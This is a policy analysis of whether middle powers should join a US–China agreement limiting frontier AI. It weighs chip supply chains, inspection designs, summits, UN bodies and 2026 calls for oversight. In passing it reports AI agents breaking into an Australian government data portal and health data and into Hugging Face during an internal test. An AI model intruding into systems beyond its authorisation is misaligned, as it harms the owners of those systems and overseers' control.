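Two governments can agree faster than twenty. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 81% with two governments and only 12% with twenty. Negotiators can improve those odds by trading concessions, but that takes time.

Delays in approving changes would especially damage a cap on training, because members would have to keep lowering the cap as training became more efficient. MIRI's draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore limits how many parties must approve a change.

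A small group can also keep secrets better, since each extra government gives spies another place to steal from. But the US government fears Chinese inspectors far more than Canadian ones, so once the United States and China had admitted each other's inspectors, including a third country would add less risk.

The best argument for an agreement between only the United States and China is that they do most of the AI development it would limit. They hold 90% of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight, according to figures from South Korea's science ministry quoted in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that some describe a two-country treaty as more feasible in the short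 term.

That advantage would not last. MIRI's draft estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if the US and China both halted with no enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The US and China could run an alert system or a short delay by themselves, but a halt lasting decades would need other states.

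### Do the people at risk deserve a say?

About four in five people live outside the United States and China, and an engineered epidemic would affect them too. Australia has already had an AI incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a government data portal, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports.

A bilateral agreement could easily ignore such cases. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, expects the US–China channel to carry alerts when an agent breaks into computers in either country. Under that rule, the Australian breach would not trigger an alert. Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to change the rule, because each is negotiating to protect itself.

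Some third countries may also be easier targets for AI misuse. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that misuse could do its earliest and worst damage in middle powers, where governments have paid less attention to AI and criminals can find rich populations to blackmail.

This argument applies equally to Chad and Canada, so it is no basis for choosing which states get the few seats. It is also a stronger case for warning states than for giving them a veto, since a state that blocks an agreement prolongs the danger for everyone else. Washington and Beijing could promise to alert any country whose systems an AI agent had entered, without giving that country any vote.

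### Who controls the supply chain?

Economists measure market concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the results. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this measure to the inputs for AI.

| Input | Score | Where the main producers are |
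|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Gallium, a metal used in electronics | About 9,800 | China |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | United States |
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | United States, China |

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea therefore control inputs that American AI companies cannot quickly replace. But this power is hard to use in small amounts. Akimitsu finds that each input makes up so little of the final cost that raising its price would hardly matter, so a supplier's only serious threat is to stop selling.

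Carrying out that threat would hurt the supplier too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that South Korean memory makers depend on imported machinery and chemicals. Leicht accepts that chip-supplying countries have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, makes a different objection, that private companies have overtaken middle powers in shaping AI. This is less true of the supply chain than of the models. ASML, for instance, cannot export its most advanced chipmaking machines without a Dutch government licence.

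A better reason to include the suppliers is that they have information that would help track AI chips and the equipment used to make them. An international register of AI chips would have to begin with production records, and TSMC's would show how many chips it had packaged. Memory makers could provide a second count. ASML knows where it has installed its machines, which would help inspectors look for a secret chip factory. Japan's sales of wafers and chemicals would give only a rough idea of what factories were making. Taiwan therefore matters most for a chip register, followed by South Korea and the Netherlands, with Japan some way behind.

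Taiwan is also the hardest to include, because Beijing considers it part of China and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. It could be included in other ways. Taiwan takes part in APEC under the name "Chinese Taipei", and TSMC could report to a register as a company.

### Where could the work go?

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that developers can usually avoid a local ban on a technology by moving. A US–China cap might therefore lead AI developers to move to countries that have not signed it.

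Japan could soon have the equipment for a training run that the United States and China might have banned. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. In the earlier example, 32,000 chips performed 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. It would take 27,500 of those chips about 105 days, and Rubin chips are faster. Nobody has suggested that Noetra would break a treaty.

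Other candidates are less obvious. Kazakhstan's government has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia, and its AI company Humain has built a platform on an open Chinese model.

Washington licenses exports of the chips, so it could block many of these moves without the host country signing anything, if it chose to. It has much less practical control over chips that Huawei makes in China, although it claims that its rules cover them. Chips already abroad would also be harder to control.

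This argument supports including any country with large AI data centres or firm plans for them, such as Japan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. It gives no reason to include countries that lack the chips or the electricity. However, the list would grow as developers needed fewer chips to achieve the same result.

### Neutral ground

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that "technological swing states", middle powers with technical ability and freedom to manoeuvre, could mediate between Washington and Beijing. Several are trying to keep that freedom. In the summer of 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and is considering joining the Chinese organization.

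The United States and China may not let other states stay in both powers' initiatives. The Korea Times quotes the US State Department as saying that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while seriously taking part in initiatives with a competing vision. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, calls Kazakhstan's position "very precarious".

Almost any neutral country that both sides trust can host a meeting, as Switzerland did in 2024. A shared data centre where the US and China could check each other's training records would need electricity, strong security and a host government that neither side expects to seize it. Singapore might meet these requirements.

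Inspectors would need skills that few countries have. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced testers, but Beijing might not accept an American ally as neutral. Britain also cannot count on access to new models. The National reported in September that, for the first time, Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model.

Neutral inspectors may not be necessary. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missiles, and American and Chinese officials are already talking without a mediator. One trusted host might be enough, and it would not need a vote on the terms.

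### Would more members make an agreement last?

Much of the current cooperation depends on the rapport between Trump and Xi, and Trump leaves office in January 2029. An agreement with twenty members seems harder to abandon than an understanding between the two leaders.

Recent history gives little support for the idea that other members could sustain an agreement after a major power leaves. Seven countries joined the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, but Trump took the United States out in 2018. The others stayed in but could not replace the trade Iran lost to American sanctions, and Iran began breaking the limits a year later. If either the United States or China left an AI agreement, the remaining members would be in a similar position.

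Other members could at least keep an office running, with trained inspectors and records that a later president could use. A few governments would have to be willing to pay for it, but they need not be powerful. An American law would probably do more than adding countries to make an agreement harder for the next president to drop.

### One inspection, four designs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and inspectors have to check four places. The first is an American company's data centre in Texas, and the second is a Chinese company's data centre in Guizhou. The third is in Malaysia, where a local firm owns the building and rents its American chips to a Chinese company. The fourth is a warehouse full of undeclared chips in a country that has signed nothing so far.

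| Design | Who must take part | Who need not | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US–China core | The two countries, and Malaysia to let inspectors in | Other governments, though suppliers' records would help | The warehouse |
| A club of chip producers without China | The United States, the supplier countries and Malaysia | Countries with neither chip factories nor data centres | Guizhou |
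| A universal UN body | The United States, China, Malaysia and the country with the warehouse | Other members, except to approve the rules and pay | Nothing in principle |
| Middle powers alone | Malaysia and, if it joined, the country with the warehouse | The United States and China | Texas and Guizhou |

MIRI proposes **a two-state core that could expand**. The United States and China would form an executive council and could later add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Each would inspect the other's data centres. Malaysia would have to admit inspectors to the data centres it hosts, just as European countries did when they hosted American and Soviet missiles.

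The council would put pressure on countries that stayed out, first by withholding chips and imposing sanctions, and eventually by disrupting dangerous projects. It would probably find the warehouse only with help from the host country or from intelligence agencies. Malaysia would also be opening its territory under rules it had not helped write, as many non-nuclear states felt they had done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two founders might never see a reason to share power. They could reassure other countries by setting the entry terms at the start, for example by giving a vote on the cap to any country that registered its chips and admitted inspectors.

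**A chip producers' club** partly exists. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against theft and smuggling but did not promise to limit AI. The group lacks the Netherlands and Taiwan, the two suppliers with the highest scores outside China.

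*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more ambitious club of the United States, its allies and private companies. The club would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. The number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one, which would give inspectors fewer places to visit but put a great deal of power in one project.

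A group that excludes China could not send inspectors to data centres in Guizhou. China's foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". The supplier countries' records would be more useful as part of an agreement with China, but Beijing would want to see the records itself, because many of those countries also help restrict China's access to chips.

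A universal body would give every member the same duty to admit inspectors. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide limit on computing power, along with an emergency hotline, protection for whistleblowers and a promise to share the benefits of safe AI. That promise could attract countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

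Getting the largest countries to join is difficult. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares two earlier declarations. The United States and China were among 28 participants that supported one at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. More than 60 countries, including China, backed another in Paris in 2025. The additional signatories brought in more subjects, and the United States, which has most of the computing power, joined Britain in refusing to sign because the text referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

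China is more comfortable with a large forum. The Global Times commentary *What can China-US cooperation contribute* (2026) presents talks between the two powers and cooperation among smaller countries as complementary. But Trump opposes global regulation, and UN inspectors could not enter the centre in Texas without American consent. A UN body would also borrow most of its experts from a few members, since most countries cannot assess a frontier model.

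### Could middle powers act without the two?

In 2025 two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed that middle powers try to stop the development of superintelligence even if neither the United States nor China agreed at first. They reasoned that a middle power cannot win the race to build it, and can only ally itself with one of the racers and hope that the winner will respect its independence and that nobody will lose control of the technology.

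Their plan has several stages:

1. Members agree on red lines for AI research and on the penalty for crossing each one.
2. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If an outsider crosses a red line, they all impose the same penalty together, starting with tighter export controls and rising to complete economic isolation.
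4. In extreme cases, they treat dangerous AI research like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Each new member would make staying out worse for the others. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on its rival, which would then have to follow.

The population requirement is hard to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce roughly 30% of world output but have less than 10% of the world's people. Without India, they would need about four more countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil. India and the EU could barely meet both conditions by themselves, but India has just signed the American supply-chain declaration, so it would be an unlikely founder.

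Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to control American developers from abroad, but considers it politically impossible. Members would have no easy way to back out, and each could gain a lot by defecting. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, he says a superpower could offer middle powers exclusive access to its AI in return for resources or factories. If the coalition stopped selling memory chips, for instance, Washington could offer South Korea guaranteed access to the best American models if it resumed sales. The other members would then bear the cost of a boycott that no longer worked.

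The last stage carries the same risk of war as sabotage between the superpowers. The proposal's backers want to start early so that trade pressure is enough. They concede that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept almost any temporary loss. But few governments would want to risk a trade war before the danger is obvious, so the plan needs leaders who are frightened early.

The Brookings paper has a less confrontational aim, to keep middle powers from depending entirely on American or Chinese AI. It suggests that Japan, South Korea and Europe pool the resources and work that require scale, such as large training runs, computing power, energy and testing, while each country controls how it uses the results. Contributors would get access, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

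Brookings rejects using the supply chain as a weapon, because that would provoke the confrontation it wants to avoid. It still expects trouble, since Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or use its security alliances to discourage members. Noetra's cluster would run on American chips, so pooling would reduce dependence but not end it.

Money and unity are the other obstacles. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion in public money for large AI data centres, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion this year. European governments compete over where to put such projects, and Japan and South Korea do not fully trust each other with technology. Europeans built Airbus together, but it had its own balance sheet and firm orders. Gaia-X,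 a later attempt at a shared European cloud, had a standards association but little capital, and it never produced a rival to the American companies.

Some writers suggest that middle powers bargain with a superpower instead. Chatham House describes a strategy of committing fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access. Forethought, a research group, doubts that middle powers could catch up at the frontier and suggests they build the factories, batteries and semiconductors that powerful AI will need. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) warns that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

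None of these strategies aims mainly at preventing a catastrophe. A shared training project could increase the risk by creating another frontier developer. But the pooled testing that Brookings proposes would give third countries their own experts, who could judge whether American and Chinese safety claims are true.

Middle powers could also inspect one another's data centres, which requires no leverage over anyone. This would suit the kind of small partnership, built on complementary strengths, that Siyi Liu (2026) recommends in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Malaysia could register the AI chips on their territory and open their data centres to one another's inspectors. They still could not enter the sites in Texas or Guizhou, but they would find out which inspection methods work, and developers trying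 to escape a later US–China cap would have fewer places to go.

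## How have middle powers pressed for a place, and what have they won?

Middle powers have mostly sought influence by hosting meetings and writing joint statements. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a global AI summit since 2023, and in 2026 the leaders of Canada, Finland, Norway and France started initiatives of their own. Middle powers now have testing institutes, a UN scientific panel and promises from companies, but no seat in the SI Dialogue between the United States and China.

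### Four summits

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections within his party. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister and joined the United States in a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test new models before release.

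The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would set limits on severe risks and would not develop or release a model they could not keep within them. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their testing institutes. Britain and Canada, for example, arranged for theirs to work together, as the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* records. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign their statement.

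The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, did very little about catastrophe. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, complains that its statement dwelt on economic opportunity and did not build on the earlier promises. The physicist Max Tegmark wanted the summit to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements. The first 61 signatories included China and India, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", while the British government thought the text lacked practical clarity about global governance.

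In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi, the first in the global south. The United States and China both endorsed its closing declaration, which contained only voluntary commitments. By then the summits' official theme had changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". The campaign petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* treats this change as a sign of decline.

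The hosts had other goals besides safety. French President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the New Delhi summit would focus on spreading the benefits of AI to all regions. Governments with little AI industry have good reason to worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, so a host that wants their support will talk mainly about access.

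### Offers from the UN and from China

The UN gives every country a way to take part, at least in discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The panel reviews evidence, and the Dialogue brings governments together once a year, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI, so neither can take up the claimed US–China understanding about humans in military decisions.

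The Assembly approved the panel's membership by a large majority in February 2026, although the United States voted against it. Washington could not stop the panel from starting work, but it does not have to give the panel anything. The panel cannot enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results. When it published its first thematic brief on 21 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

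AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some speakers were worried about control of AI and others about fair access to it.

China mostly offers other countries access to AI technology and training. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. By the summer of 2026 the organisation had founding members, including Kazakhstan. A government that cannot build a frontier model may value Chinese technology and training more than another declaration on safety. China also gains supporters for its views on AI governance. But members have gained no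 visible role in China's AI talks with Washington.

### Carney's appeal and the June cut-off

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney made the best-known argument for the middle powers at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He urged them to stop competing for the favour of America and China and to act together, because otherwise they would "be on the menu". His speech was about power in general, including trade and security, but in June it began to look relevant to AI in particular.

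US export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline on 12 June, and users in allied countries lost access overnight. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, it was not trying to punish allies and had not seriously considered how the controls would affect them. It is harder for allies to bargain with a government that overlooks them than with one that is trying to pressure them.

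Five days later, the G7 leaders met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in Évian, France. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials had recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Both points are fair. A government that thinks a model is dangerous should be able to stop its release, and allies had no say in a decision that affected their companies and public services.

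The cut-off was temporary, but it strengthened the case for middle powers to build frontier AI themselves. Yoshua Bengio and others had already proposed this in November 2025. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes their warning that countries without their own models or chips would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Leicht still prefers that middle powers bargain for access but no longer expects this to work in every case. Mint's *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* dismisses full independence but holds that countries can still get some protection from coercion.

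Building a frontier model would do little for safety unless its owners were more careful than the companies they were trying to catch. Early access for testers would do more, but the developer or the US government can refuse it, however well funded the testers are. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million, yet it reportedly had no access to Anthropic's latest model in September. By November Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was asking for more international testing and for access to the newest American models, calling these critical matters, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

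### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The break-in at Hugging Face in July, followed by public warnings from AI researchers and executives in early September, gave governments a more immediate reason to act. On 21 September Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement in New York. Its text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

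1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crossed a capability threshold.

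Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison goes further than the statement, which asks states only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. The statement also doesn't ask anyone to slow down, although several AI industry leaders had called for a slowdown that month.

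The Finnish presidency listed 22 signatories on the day of the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries were Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open to other leaders, so later counts may be higher.

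That list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India or Brazil. Apart from the Netherlands, the group therefore lacked the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment, packaging and memory, whose records would be most useful for tracking chips. Its members did span a wide range of regions and interests. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he had joined because the risks cross borders, and that countries still had to find practical ways to bring in more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Australia had a recent reason of its own, and two days after the launch it disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into its health data.

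The first demand has a weakness, since nearly all the companies it targets are in countries that didn't sign. The EU, however, can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, builds on this point in his criticism, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while Europe and the United States could already act against AI companies under existing European law and laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would quickly end irresponsible behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

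European enforcement could probably change how companies test the models they sell in Europe. It would have less effect on models they use only internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Governments would still need some international arrangement to cover internal use. But Spielkamp is right that the European signatories could have backed their first demand with their own law on the day they made it.

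### A stability board and the Paris Call

In mid-September Carney suggested a permanent board for AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which includes the United States and China, monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations that its members can put into their own laws. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, though the board did not yet exist.

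Governments could set up such a board quickly because it needs no treaty. However, Solomon's version would also evaluate AI models before release, whereas the financial board does not inspect individual banks. The new board would therefore need American companies to hand over their unreleased models, and would face the same problem as Britain's institute.

Carney has also been inconsistent about which countries he wants to work together. In January he wanted the middle powers to combine. On 20 September, standing next to Macron, he named the United States, China, France and Canada as the countries at the forefront of AI and said they had to work together on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. A South Korean official might reasonably ask why Canada was on that list. Two days later the talks were with the G7, which excludes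 China. Each group makes sense for some purpose, but governments asked to follow Canada would want to know which one it was building.

France followed on 9 November, when Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, to launch the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The heads of state or government of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Only six governments signed, according to the Canadian government's list in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Five of them had already signed the September call.

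The Paris text was different because of the companies that signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and five others. Google, Meta and xAI, which had joined the White House Accord, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, to help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to build in ways of shutting them down. The signatories agreed to put non-sensitive test results into a shared public collection, to improve early warnings about serious incidents, including loss of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

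Some of this would help countries not invited to the US–China talks. A government without expert testers could at least read the public results. The governments also promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale cross-border harm, which a country like Australia would need after a more damaging intrusion. But France's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported technical exchanges but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

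*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal essay by a former senior official of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), argues that governments can create new bodies quickly when they want to. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both support the point about speed, but the United States helped found them, so they are weaker evidence that middle powers could create an AI agency against American wishes.

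### Three leaders in Shenzhen

Ten days after the Paris meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met for about an hour and a half at a villa outside Shenzhen. Xi had welcomed Carney and other leaders for the APEC summit, but neither Carney nor European governments took part in the villa meeting. A Chinese official said the Europeans would have been welcome, though nobody had formally invited them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Making history’*. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called it a "huge mistake" for big countries to think they could decide the future of the whole world.

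The meeting was mainly about nuclear weapons and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Apart from Putin's remark about watching for threats from AI, early accounts reported no decisions on the subject. The Straits Times noted that smaller countries were unnerved by the prospect of three men dividing the world into spheres of influence.

The guest list revealed more about the AI talks than the results did. Russia has little of the world's AI computing power, but Putin was there because of his nuclear arsenal, his war and his friendly relations with the other two leaders. If Trump and Xi ever add a third country to their talks, they may not choose the one with the best testers or the most useful chip records.

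The meeting also fits a criticism of Carney that *The Economist* had made the month before. In an essay republished by Hindustan Times, it judged the response to his Davos speech "distinctly patchy" and argued that he had misidentified the danger, because collusion between great powers was doing more harm than the rivalry he had warned of. A middle power can sometimes stand up to one great power, as Denmark did over Greenland with European help, but it has less chance against two that agree. *The Economist* thought neither Trump nor Xi was inclined to accept more outside oversight of their national AI champions.

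Middle powers also depend on the United States and China for different things. Officials in Tokyo told *The Economist* that only the United States could deter China, and a senior European complained that Canada could risk defying Washington because it had less to fear from Russia. Withholding chip materials from the United States to win a seat in AI talks would be risky for Japan, which may need American forces to defend it.

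### Who speaks for the rest?

Carney, Stubb and Macron lead rich Western countries, and many governments in the global south have not accepted them as spokesmen. *The Economist* found that Brazil, India and South Africa were not sure who had appointed Canada to lead. South Africa still signed the September call, so such doubts do not always prevent cooperation on a particular text.

Gillwald (2026) explains the doubts in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*. She credits Carney with admitting that the old international rules never served every nation equally and that countries like Canada went along with this because they benefited. But countries that the rules rarely protected have less reason to regret losing them. She also noticed that the talk at Davos was about war and great powers, with little on how AI could deepen inequality or what poorer countries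 might gain from it.

Similar complaints followed the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI in September. According to IPS Journal's essay, the speakers other than member countries' representatives included no women and no one from the global south or civil society. The panel's other chair, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa of the Philippines, could have spoken alongside Bengio.

Western sponsors would recruit governments more easily if they offered something in return. The September call at least promises access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, though it sets aside no money for either. China's new organisation competes for the same governments, and the sponsors will struggle to win them over with incident reports alone.

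### What they have won

The table shows whether the two AI powers and Britain backed each of the main statements when the sponsors launched it.

| Statement | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
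| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | No |

Only two statements have both the United States and China as signatories, and neither required them to change anything. Middle powers have had to choose between getting both countries to sign and securing more demanding terms.

The testing institutes are the most solid achievement. They employ people who can evaluate frontier models, and Britain's institute has measured how far Chinese open-weight models trail American ones. Either superpower can use that evidence. The UN panel gives smaller countries a source of advice that neither superpower controls. The institutes and the panel both depend on what companies choose to show them.

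Middle powers' influence over the US–China talks is much harder to find. What Trump and Xi agreed resembles some of what the September call had requested a few days earlier, such as sharing reports of serious incidents. But Bessent and his Chinese counterparts had met on 20 September, the day before Stubb and Støre published their text, and Washington had already proposed incident alerts by then. Neither government has said that other countries would receive the alerts. The nearest thing to an opening for them is the commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which listed a wider framework for other countries among the subjects for November but did not offer them a place in the talks.

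Britain will try again in the G20, whose members include the United States, China and most of the larger middle powers. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, and that he wanted members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he has four aims: human control of AI, openness from developers, oversight by independent experts, and keeping the technology away from "bad actors". The G20 works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block the compact or weaken it until it resembled the New Delhi declaration.
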